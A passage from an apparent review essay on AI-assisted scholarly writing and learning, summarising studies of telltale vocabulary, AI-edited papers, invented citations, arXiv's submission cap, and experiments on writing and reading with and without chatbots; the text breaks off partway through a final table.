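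Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found the same rise and fall in the abstracts of almost 640,000 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). Use of "delve" and "insight" peaked and then declined, while use of "across" and average word length kept rising. Authors may avoid a word once it becomes notorious, and newer models may write differently. Authors may also pick up these words from their reading and use them when writing without AI. A list of telltale words from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to papers from 2026, and it cannot show whether a particular paper from any year is AI-assisted.

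### From words to the share of papers

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses word counts from 1.2 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how many were written with AI's help. For each word, it fits a line to the word's frequency in the five years to 2022 and extends the line to predict how often the word would have appeared without AI.

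By this reckoning, "these" should have appeared in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 per cent. The gap of 17 points understates AI use, because AI also edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Editing could add the word only to the 67 per cent that would otherwise have lacked it. Seventeen points out of 67 is 25 per cent, so AI had edited at least a quarter of the abstracts. The true share must be higher, because a model does not put "these" into everything it edits.

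The researchers then replaced the single word with a list and counted the papers that contained at least one word from it. With a long enough list, almost every AI-edited paper contains a listed word, and the minimum estimate comes close to the true share. If the list is too long, almost every paper written without AI contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers therefore chose the list that gave the highest estimate with an acceptable margin of error. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

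The estimated share of full papers with any AI editing, in any part, was 19 per cent for 2023, 52 per cent for 2024 and 89 per cent for December 2025. In extracts of equal length, the share that month was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. Over the whole of 2025, it was 37 per cent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for papers from other countries, which suggests that much of the use is for help with English. The main weakness is the extended line, which makes the estimate too high if people's own vocabulary has shifted since 2022, for instance because they imitate AI.

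### What the counts show about the humanities

No comparable estimate exists for the humanities. Thelwall and Kousha compared 73 MDPI journals, and only *Religions* is clearly a humanities journal. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of its articles containing a given marker word rose by 5 percentage points, averaged across the 80 words. In *Information*, which covers information science and technology, the average rise was 12 points.

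The 5-point rise in *Religions* does not mean that AI touched 5 per cent of its articles. *Vaccines* and *Cells* also rose by 5 points, and Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in most papers in that part of the literature. The average includes many rare words, which can only rise a little. The rise also depends on how often authors used the words before. Suppose that AI edits half the articles in two journals, and that a fifth of the edited articles contain "nuanced". If 1 per cent of articles in the first journal contained the word before, the share rises to 10.5 per cent. If 10 per cent did in the second, as might happen in a field that values nuance, the share rises only to 15 per cent. The second journal would appear to use AI about half as much as the first. *Religions* may therefore have had less AI use than *Information*, or its authors' vocabulary may already have been closer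 to a chatbot's.

Historians and literary scholars also publish much of their best work as monographs, book-length studies of one subject, and researchers can learn almost nothing about these from a single publisher's journals. A monograph published in 2025 may have gone to the press in 2023, after its author had drafted most of it without ChatGPT. Many monographs are in French, German or other languages, which lists of English words cannot cover. Counting the books that contain a given word would also work poorly, because books are so long. In 2021, 30 per cent of articles contained "crucial". If the same were true of each chapter in a twelve-chapter book, about 99 per cent of books would have contained the word before ChatGPT existed, and AI could hardly have raised the figure. Researchers could count chapters instead, but they would need publishers to hand over the full text, as MDPI did.

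### More papers and less informative prose

If AI makes papers quicker to write, scholars may write more of them. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on three servers, one of which, SSRN, covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract the detector flagged, and compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

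Adopting AI was associated with 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60 per cent more on SSRN. On SSRN, the increase was 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference fits the idea that AI mainly saves the work of writing in a second language.

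The study doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Authors who write more give the detector more chances to flag something, and they may turn to AI in years when they have several papers to finish. In the later survey by Anthropic, users of coding agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had not submitted more articles to journals. Either they were already busier, or agents help more with starting papers than with finishing them.

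The *Science* paper's most important finding for the humanities is that papers in more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The researchers measured complexity by the length of the sentences and words in each abstract, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

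Economists would explain this by signalling. When careful, complicated prose took effort, it was weak evidence that the author had mastered the subject. Once a model can write such prose for the author, it is no longer evidence of mastery, and may even be a sign that the author had little else to offer. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who lose this clue may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gains outsiders had made with AI.

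This reasoning should carry over to the humanities, though the measurement may not. SSRN's humanities papers are mixed in with law and social science, and the study gives no separate result for them. The researchers also allowed at most 18 months for publication, and many humanities articles would take longer to appear. Reviewers of history articles look for well-chosen quotations and telling comparisons, which are harder to produce without knowing the material, rather than long words and sentences. A fluent summary of existing scholarship used to be evidence that a student or job applicant had read it, but it is now much weaker evidence.

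The study gives some evidence against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same famous works. Adopters cited slightly newer and less-cited work than before, and were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, although this last result was not statistically significant on SSRN. But citing a book does not prove that the author read it. Someone who asks AI to summarise research instead of reading it, as some of the digital humanists did, could cite more books while reading fewer.

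### Narrower topics

Other evidence suggests that AI use narrows the focus of research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), since accepted by *Nature*, examines 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified the 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

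To measure breadth, the researchers used another model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI spread across that space. The papers that used AI spread 4.63 per cent less, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. A topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost none of this concentration. Data availability explained much more, as AI research was concentrated where data were plentiful.

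Most of these papers used machine learning to analyse data, often long before chatbots existed, so the figures do not measure the effects of AI writing, let alone of agents in a history department. The two studies are compatible, since an author can cite a wider range of work on a narrower range of topics.

The explanation applies more widely than the figures do. Historians who delegate their searching to agents will find it easiest to ask questions that digitised, searchable sources can answer. An agent can search the German patent registers, but not the records in a parish chest that nobody has photographed. A historian can still visit the parish, but a colleague who works from digitised sources will publish sooner. This pull towards digitised material began with keyword search, and nobody has yet measured how much AI adds to it.

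### Invented references

Citations to works that do not exist are a less ambiguous sign of AI use than fashionable verbs. Researchers at Columbia University searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for such citations and published the results in *The Lancet*. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented citation. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Even then, more than 99 per cent of papers had none that could be detected, though most showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Most authors, then, either checked their references or did not take them from a chatbot.

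Invented references may be harder to detect in the humanities. A reference to a medical article usually leads to an entry in a database, so a program can check thousands in a day. A footnote may cite a letter in a box in a county record office, and only a person who goes there, or writes to the archivist, can find out whether it exists. In the physics comparison of AI-supplied references, wrong details were far more common than invented papers. A real book that does not say what the footnote claims is even harder to catch than either. Thomas's own misquotations show that such errors are older than AI.

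### A cap on submissions

CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv risk a year's suspension. arXiv's moderators require incontrovertible evidence, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

On 1 October arXiv went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people used to be limited by how fast they could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who exceeded the usual pace. AI has removed that limit. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice and improves its tools.

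The cap made no visible difference at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's submissions at about 42,000, 4 per cent more than in September. Average growth over the previous two years was just under 3 per cent a month. One month is too short to judge by, and submissions might have risen faster without the cap. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) had already pointed out that a team can get round the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors.

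Some scientists object to the principle. Avasthi (2026) argued that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. She saw nothing wrong with researchers using agents to move from one question to the next in days, as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. She disclosed at the start of her post that she had told Claude her grievances, had it organise them, and then argued with it and revised the draft.

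Her objection would be weaker in the humanities, where publication has long depended on how much editors and reviewers have time to read. The humanities have no equivalent of arXiv on the same scale, so a surge of AI-assisted work would arrive at journals and university presses. A reviewer can skim a ten-page physics preprint, but assessing a 300-page monograph takes days, and the reviewer is usually one of a handful of people who know the sources. Presses could have agents do the first reading, but a book's claim to originality often lies in its disagreement with those few people, so they would still have to read it.

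## Experiments on writing with AI and then without it

Three teams have had some people write with AI and others without it, then tested what everyone could do unaided. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, reported that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote them afterwards and had less connected brain activity while writing. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI knew more about their subject a week later. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that people who practised cover letters with an AI tool wrote better ones without it the next day. The three teams set different tasks and measured different things, so their results may not be as contradictory as they look.

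### Brain activity and forgotten quotations

Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 university students write essays in three sessions. The same 18 students used ChatGPT each time, another 18 used a search engine and the other 18 wrote unaided. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The experiment took four months.

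While the students wrote, electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to calculate connectivity, or how closely the signal at one electrode tracks the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the students with no tool, weaker in the search-engine group, and weakest in those with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and after the first session 83 per cent of them (15 of 18) could not correctly quote from what they had just written. In the fourth session, the students who had given up ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta brain-wave bands. The researchers took this as a sign that the earlier help had a lasting harmful effect, which they called cognitive debt.

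Scientists soon warned in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* against reading too much into such a small experiment. In a reply to the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design like this needs about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and about 100 for the 80 per cent chance that many psychologists accept. The final session had only 18 people, about nine switching in each direction, and some comparisons of essays on a single topic used two to four essays per group.

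The brain results have further problems. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose the pairs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers corrected for this in some comparisons but did not report how strictly. They also counted a connection as significant only if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with a low count did not necessarily have weak connections. In some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy as easily as less thought.

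The quotation result is harder to attribute to chance, but it is narrow, since a student who cannot recall a sentence of her essay on Ballard may still be able to explain why the laundry entries vary. The researchers also asked participants about the argument of their essays, a better check of understanding, but did not report the answers. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tool, which does not fit the idea that memory suffers more as help increases. For the fourth session, the paper's results and discussion sections report the quotation result in opposite directions. Students in that session also wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group kept its old tool for comparison, so the effect of switching tools cannot be separated from the effect of familiarity with the topic.

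### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of the subject directly. They gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic most of them knew little about (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing tool CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned each student either to a room where students could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen, or to one where they could use only resources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later the students came back, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten new questions and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help.

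Students without AI got 56.3 per cent of the first test right. Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a lead of 0.27 SD, or a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76 per cent of their original lead. The lead was still 0.27 SD because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out, with an SD of about 19 points instead of 25. Chance alone would produce a lead as large as either of these about three times in a hundred.

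The averages include the roughly one-third of students who were allowed to use AI but didn't. Permission changed the behaviour of 67 per cent of students, so the average gain of 6.7 points implies a gain of 10 points, or 0.40 SD, for those who used AI. Students in the AI room were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules of the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating, rather than learning, could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain.

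A more interesting explanation is how the students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Those with AI spent 48 per cent of that time writing and 49 per cent reading and searching, compared with 53 and 44.5 per cent for those without it. So the students with AI used it for some of the drafting and put the time saved into finding out about carbon capture. They also enjoyed the work more.

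The essays provided similar but weaker evidence. Graders with postgraduate degrees marked them without knowing who had used AI, and the researchers averaged these marks with an AI model's. In the first session, the AI group's essays were hardly better. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the AI group wrote more clearly (by 0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26 SD). But the graders scored five qualities, and neither gain would be significant after a strict correction for testing all five. The 0.20 SD gain in overall quality could easily be due to chance.

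Students in the bottom quarter by grades or by SAT score (the American admissions test) gained least, about 0.05 SD, while those in the upper quarters mostly gained between 0.2 and 0.4 SD. That would widen existing gaps if it held in ordinary courses. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their later score by 25 points, about five times the real effect. Those who had used it guessed 3.8 points, which was close.

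### Tutoring use and outsourcing use

Contractor and Reyes kept the ChatGPT logs, so they could see what students had asked for. A language model labelled each conversation by whether the AI had worked with the student or done the work. About half of the AI users (49 per cent) made tutoring use of it, 32 per cent made outsourcing use, and the rest did both or chatted about something else. The table gives each group's lead over students without AI, in SDs:

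| | Tutoring use | Outsourcing use |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Unaided test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Unaided test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Students who had AI draft for them handed in much better essays, but they had no advantage when they later wrote alone. The tutoring group showed a lead only on the second essay.

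The table is weaker evidence than the main experiment. It covers about 35 students in one column and 23 in the other, and in both columns the leads in unaided work a week later could be due to chance. More importantly, students were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, and keener students would probably have done better a week later anyway. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one kind of use would test whether that made the difference. The figures also show no sign that outsourcing left students worse off than those who never had AI; at worst, they gained nothing from the 35-minute task.

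The line between the two kinds of use is blurry. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) asked 97 university students to write an essay synthesising two texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education. This task is closer to humanities coursework than either of the other essay tasks. The researchers sorted 564 prompts by whether the student directed the work and whether the prompt concerned a detail or the whole text. For example, a student who asks what an assumption in one text means is directing work on a detail, while one who asks for a 300-word synthesis is handing the whole task to the AI.

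Students who sent more prompts differed from those who sent fewer mainly in how much they had known beforehand, although they also tended to write less of the essay themselves. Sorting the students by the content of their prompts produced five groups with different habits, which ranged from looking up vocabulary, through directing the structure of the essay, to handing over comprehension altogether. A student can send twenty prompts about vocabulary and still do all the thinking, or hand all of it over in a single prompt. Poquet and colleagues did not test what the students had learned, so their study cannot show which of the five habits harms learning most.

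Surveys are a poor substitute for logs in measuring how students use AI. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university and classed only 4.5 per cent as dependent on AI, whereas logs at Middlebury showed outsourcing by 32 per cent of users. The definitions differ, but Contractor and Reyes also found that students reported less drafting and editing by AI than their logs showed. Hossain notes that the students who used AI most deliberately scored lowest on the survey's measure of writing outcomes, because its questions asked what students had achieved with AI and so favoured those who relied on it most.

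### Learning from a good example

If people learn nothing from outsourcing their writing, they should also learn nothing from a tool that rewrites a whole letter at the press of a button. When Lira and colleagues described their experiment to 150 people beforehand, 65 per cent predicted that practising alone would improve writing more than practising with the AI tool.

In the experiment, 2,238 adults recruited online first rewrote a bad cover letter and read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as cutting words and formatting a text to make it easy to navigate. Some then practised on a second letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to those principles, others practised without the tool, and others did not practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, with a bonus at stake. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.38 SD higher than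 those who had practised without it, and 0.41 SD higher a day later. The AI group had spent slightly less time practising (3.7 minutes against 4.2) and had typed about a quarter as much.

The researchers suspected that people were learning from the example the tool produced, and tested this in a second experiment with 2,003 people. One group only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten and could not edit it. They did as well on the unaided test as people who had used the tool, and both groups did clearly better than people who had practised alone. Lira and colleagues conclude that AI can reduce effort and still increase learning if it makes practice more useful, here by showing people a strong version of the letter they were working on. In a further experiment, the AI group outperformed people who had received feedback from professional editors by 0.20 SD, although readers choosing whom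 to interview preferred neither group.

The size of these gains depends on how the letters were marked. An AI model, GPT-4o, scored them on the same five principles that the tool applied, so anyone who imitated the tool's output would score well. Two people who marked a sample of 100 letters broadly agreed with its scores (a correlation of 0.70). But when other people picked the letter more likely to win an interview, letters by people who had practised with AI won slightly more of their comparisons (54 per cent) than letters by people who had practised alone (50 per cent).

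Practising alone was also a weak alternative to using AI. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. Four minutes of rewriting without feedback teaches little, so the AI displaced almost nothing of value. A seminar paper with a teacher's comments would be a stronger alternative.

The qualities of a good cover letter are also visible on the page, where anyone can copy the short sentences and clear headings. Lira and colleagues themselves doubt that this carries over to subjects such as mathematics, where the final answer does not reveal the method. Much of history has the same problem. A reader of Ulrich's article can see that help in the house explains the washing entries, but not how many evenings she spent ticking boxes or which explanations she rejected. An AI-written example could probably teach a student to introduce a quotation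 or shape a paragraph, but it is much less likely to teach her to notice that June 1792 has unusually few washing entries.

### Comparing the tasks

| | Kosmyna and colleagues | Contractor and Reyes | Lira and colleagues, first experiment on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 university students | 211 undergraduates | 2,238 adults online |
| Task | Essays on set topics | Learn a technical topic and write about 500 words | Rewrite a cover letter |
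| Work with AI | Three sessions | Up to 35 minutes, once | About 4 minutes, once |
| What AI did | Helped with the essay | Mostly explained, sometimes drafted | Rewrote the whole letter |
| Unaided test | Quoting the essay; a final essay without ChatGPT | Test the same day; test and essay a week later | New letter the same day and a day later |
| Result for AI users | Worse | Better | Better |

A person could easily do badly in the first column and well in the second. For example, someone who lets ChatGPT write her paragraph on the cost of carbon capture may forget the wording but remember the cost. The results conflict only if memory for wording, knowledge of a subject and skill in a form of writing rise and fall together, and these experiments give no evidence that they must.

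The rewards matter too. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers as well as for good essays, and Lira and colleagues told people in advance that they would have to write without AI for a bonus. Both arrangements gave people a reason to learn, whereas most courses mark the finished essay, even if AI wrote it. The Middlebury students also had to stay in the room if they finished early, so they could use any time an AI explanation saved them for reading. Students at home could spend that time on something else, so Contractor and Reyes decline to conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. In the EEG study, by contrast, participants complained of too little time, which may have led the ChatGPT group to copy more than they otherwise would have.

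Other experiments are consistent with a modest average gain, but their results vary widely. Contractor and Reyes compared their own result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average effect of 0.18 SD. Losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner. For example, high-school students solved more mathematics problems with GPT-4 but then scored 0.19 SD lower in an exam without it.

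None of the three experiments tested a term paper, a thesis or years of practice. The longest task was 500 words on a technical subject, and the researchers supplied the question and an introductory text. A term paper takes weeks and a thesis takes years, and choosing the question is a large part of both. A 35-minute experiment is too short for a discovery like Ulrich's about her laundry counts, so it cannot show whether using AI makes such discoveries less likely.

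The participants also used chatbots or a simple rewriting tool, not agents. At Middlebury, AI took over some of the writing and the students read more. An agent would take over the reading too, and the extra reading that produced the gain would disappear unless students chose to keep reading. None of the three teams followed participants for years. They also didn't test whether people gave up sooner once the help was removed, as some experiments on reading and problem-solving have done.

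### Whether AI makes texts more alike

A student might learn as much with AI as without it and still write an essay much like everyone else's. This wouldn't show up in her test score, but it would matter to a discipline such as history, because historians learn from one another's disagreements and odd observations.

The strongest evidence that AI narrows writing comes from Moon and colleagues (2025). In their three studies of 2,200 college-admissions essays, as summarised by Hossain, adding human essays to the collection widened its range of meaning two to eight times more than adding GPT-4 essays did. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted the prompts and the model's settings. Padmakumar and He (2024), also summarised by Hossain, ran a controlled experiment with argumentative essays and found that people who wrote with a model's help produced less varied content than those who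 wrote alone. Kosmyna and colleagues found that essays within each group resembled one another in phrases, topics and the names they mentioned.

Contractor and Reyes found no convergence. They turned each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared every pair of essays on the same question from the same group. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

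which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the essays have nothing to do with each other. Essays by students without AI had an average similarity of 0.774, and access to AI changed this by 0.001. For scale, two essays on the same topic scored 0.78 if they answered the same question and 0.71 if they answered different ones, so the effect of AI was about a seventieth of the effect of changing the question.

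Part of the disagreement comes from how much of the text AI wrote. Moon and colleagues compared human essays with essays written entirely by GPT-4. At Middlebury, a detector attributed about 25 per cent of the text in the AI group to AI, against 13 per cent in the other group, where most of the hits were presumably false alarms or cheating. So the students were still writing most of their essays themselves. The tasks also differed. Admissions essays are about applicants' own lives, so they start out varied and AI can make them much more alike. The essays about carbon capture would have been similar with or without ChatGPT, because all the students had read the same 1,300 words on the subject.

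The average similarity between essays can also miss a loss of variety that grows with the number of writers. Suppose that 100 students each make 19 points about Ballard's diary that all the others make, and one point that nobody else makes. Any two essays then share 95 per cent of their points, and the class as a whole makes 119 different points. If AI removes the unique point from every essay, the shared proportion rises only from 95 to 100 per cent, but the class now makes 19 different points instead of 119. Essays in the Middlebury experiment came in small groups that answered the same question, and were compared two at a time, so the experiment was not designed to detect this kind of loss. Moon and colleagues measured the range of the whole collection, which is closer to what a discipline would lose if all its members delegated their drafts.

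## Experiments on reading with AI and then without it

At Middlebury, AI saved students some drafting time, which they spent reading. In other studies, people used AI to help with the reading itself, and afterwards they usually did somewhat worse than those who had read without it, though the texts were very short.

### How readers understand a text

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, draw on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's 1988 account of comprehension, which has three levels. The surface structure is the words and grammar, the textbase is the set of ideas the sentences state, and the situation model is the reader's picture of what the text is about. Readers build this model by inference, linking parts of the text to each other and to what they already know.

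In Ballard's entry of January 1796, the surface is the phrase "my house up in arms". The textbase is that she came home from a delivery and found the house in that state. To conclude that the house became disorderly whenever Ballard left it, Ulrich had to connect the entry with others and with what she knew about housekeeping in the 1790s.

A student who reads the conclusion in a one-line summary will understand it, but her mental model will be of the summary rather than the text. She will not have practised the inferences that lead to the conclusion or learned details that might later make her doubt it. She may also forget it sooner, because people remember material better when they have worked on its meaning.

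By the same account, a chatbot can also help by defining a hard word or explaining an allusion, which leaves the reader more attention for inference. Simplifying the text is less certain to help. According to Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension*, AI can make a text look suitable for younger readers, but the few studies of whether this improves comprehension have mixed results.

### Giving up sooner

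*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited through an online platform. (This is a different Liu from the one whose team compared summaries.) In each experiment, one group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and another without it. Everyone then answered three questions without AI.

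The first two experiments used fractions. In the first, people who had practised with AI solved 57 per cent of the test problems, and those who had practised without it solved 73 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and AI helped weak participants reach that minimum. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The AI group then solved 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent, and the gap shrank from 0.42 SD to 0.19.

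The third experiment tested reading with 201 participants, using questions from free SAT practice material. Each question gave two short texts on a topic and asked people to choose, from four options, how the second writer would respond to the first. In one pair, the first writer argues that video-game tournaments are not sports because they involve little exertion. The second replies that archery and shooting also depend more on accuracy than on exertion. Answering correctly requires drawing an inference from both texts.

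Everyone answered the first question without help. Then 104 people answered five more with GPT-5, while the other 97 answered the same five with a sidebar of general test-taking tips, so that both groups would lose a sidebar before the last three questions. The researchers excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or got the first question wrong. Of the remaining 168, those who had practised with AI got 76 per cent of the last three questions right and the others got 89 per cent, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations.

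The AI group also skipped 8 per cent of these questions, compared with 1 per cent for the others. A question counted as skipped if someone pressed the skip button or answered in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. Pay did not depend on the answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, meaning that people were less willing to keep working at something difficult. Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in scores. On the questions they attempted, people in the AI group got about 83 per cent right and the others about 90 per cent.

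Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves. The experiments tested neither idea, and there are more ordinary explanations. The people without AI had just worked through five questions themselves, so they were better warmed up. Because pay was flat, participants also had little reason to make an effort once the assistant was gone. Adults do not lose the ability to read in ten minutes, and a three-question test straight after practice cannot show whether the gap would last until the next day. Liu and colleagues fear that such effects build up over years, but they did not follow anyone for that long.

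What people asked the AI for seems to have made a difference to their test results. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, as they did at Middlebury, and the more determined ones may have preferred hints.

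### An assistant that waits for the request

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested fractions again in August 2026, with 704 British adults (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). Their assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only when someone asked for one. The researchers also warned people that they would take the test without AI. After ten practice problems, people who had practised with the assistant solved 62 per cent of the test problems and people who had practised without AI solved 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of those with the assistant ever asked for a complete answer.

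This result is compatible with the earlier one. Maier and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, so they could easily have missed one of 0.19 SD, the size Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. The small gap Maier and colleagues found was in the same direction.

After each problem, some participants also received feedback that an AI model wrote from the record of their requests. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problem. It did not tell them to ask for less. With this feedback, the odds of requesting a complete answer to a given problem fell by about half, and the odds of solving each test problem were about 1.5 times as high. The feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to request complete answers repeatedly.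 After requesting one, 56 per cent of people with feedback requested another for the next problem, compared with 70 per cent of people without it.

Maier and colleagues also tried a points scheme that gave less credit for answers obtained with more help. People used the assistant less but did no better on the test. The gain from feedback is uncertain, because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. People who received feedback alone scored 67 per cent, about the same as those who had never had AI, so feedback may have protected their practice without adding to it. A reading assistant could give similar feedback, for example by telling a student that she has requested summaries of four chapters and opened only one.

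### A chatbot or a notebook

The tests on fractions and SAT passages came minutes after the practice, but Kreijkes and colleagues tested pupils three days after they had studied. The study took place in seven English schools in 2024 with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15, and the analysis included 344 of them. Each pupil read two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot that ran GPT-3.5. For the other passage, one group took notes without the chatbot, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. The pupils did not know that a test would follow.

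| Average score three days later | First group: chatbot | First group: notes | Second group: chatbot | Second group: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Facts in the passage (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

The comprehension questions required pupils to connect ideas from different parts of the passage, as in Kintsch's situation model. Pupils scored about 0.4 SD higher after taking notes than after using the chatbot, both on these questions and on the factual ones. Taking notes while using the chatbot brought only about a third of that gain, perhaps because many pupils pasted the chatbot's replies into their notes. For a quarter of them, more than 70 per cent of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's text.

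In the first group, 42 per cent of pupils preferred the chatbot and 27 per cent preferred taking notes. Pupils also rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning, so their impressions did not match the results. They used the chatbot actively, most often asking for background and further explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passage, so anything they learned about Mandela's life beyond it earned no marks. In six of the 4,929 prompts, pupils questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted.

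The study had no group that simply read, so it shows that taking notes worked better than using a chatbot, but not that the chatbot did any harm. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, partly fills this gap. Participants read passages on the natural and social sciences in full, then either re-read them or studied a guide written by ChatGPT. Those who studied the guides did not score higher on tests than those who re-read, although people enjoyed the guides more. When a guide left blanks to fill in, people did better on the questions that matched the blanks and were less overconfident. In both studies, the most helpful aids were those that made readers write something down.

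### Choosing and checking sources

In these experiments the researchers chose the texts, but scholars also have to decide what to read. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, asked 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. They asked half to use ChatGPT and half to use Google with its AI summaries switched off. Only 35 finished, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google.

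On the final test, ChatGPT users averaged 11.6 out of 17 and Google users 12.9. If the tools made no difference, a gap that large in Google's favour would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The Google group did clearly better on two of the nine multiple-choice questions, one on interpreting a nutrition label (95 per cent correct against 57) and one on comparing animal and plant protein (57 per cent against 21). Differences on two of nine questions, among 35 people, are weak evidence, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

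The diaries that participants kept are more informative about how they searched:

| Share of diary entries that mention | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
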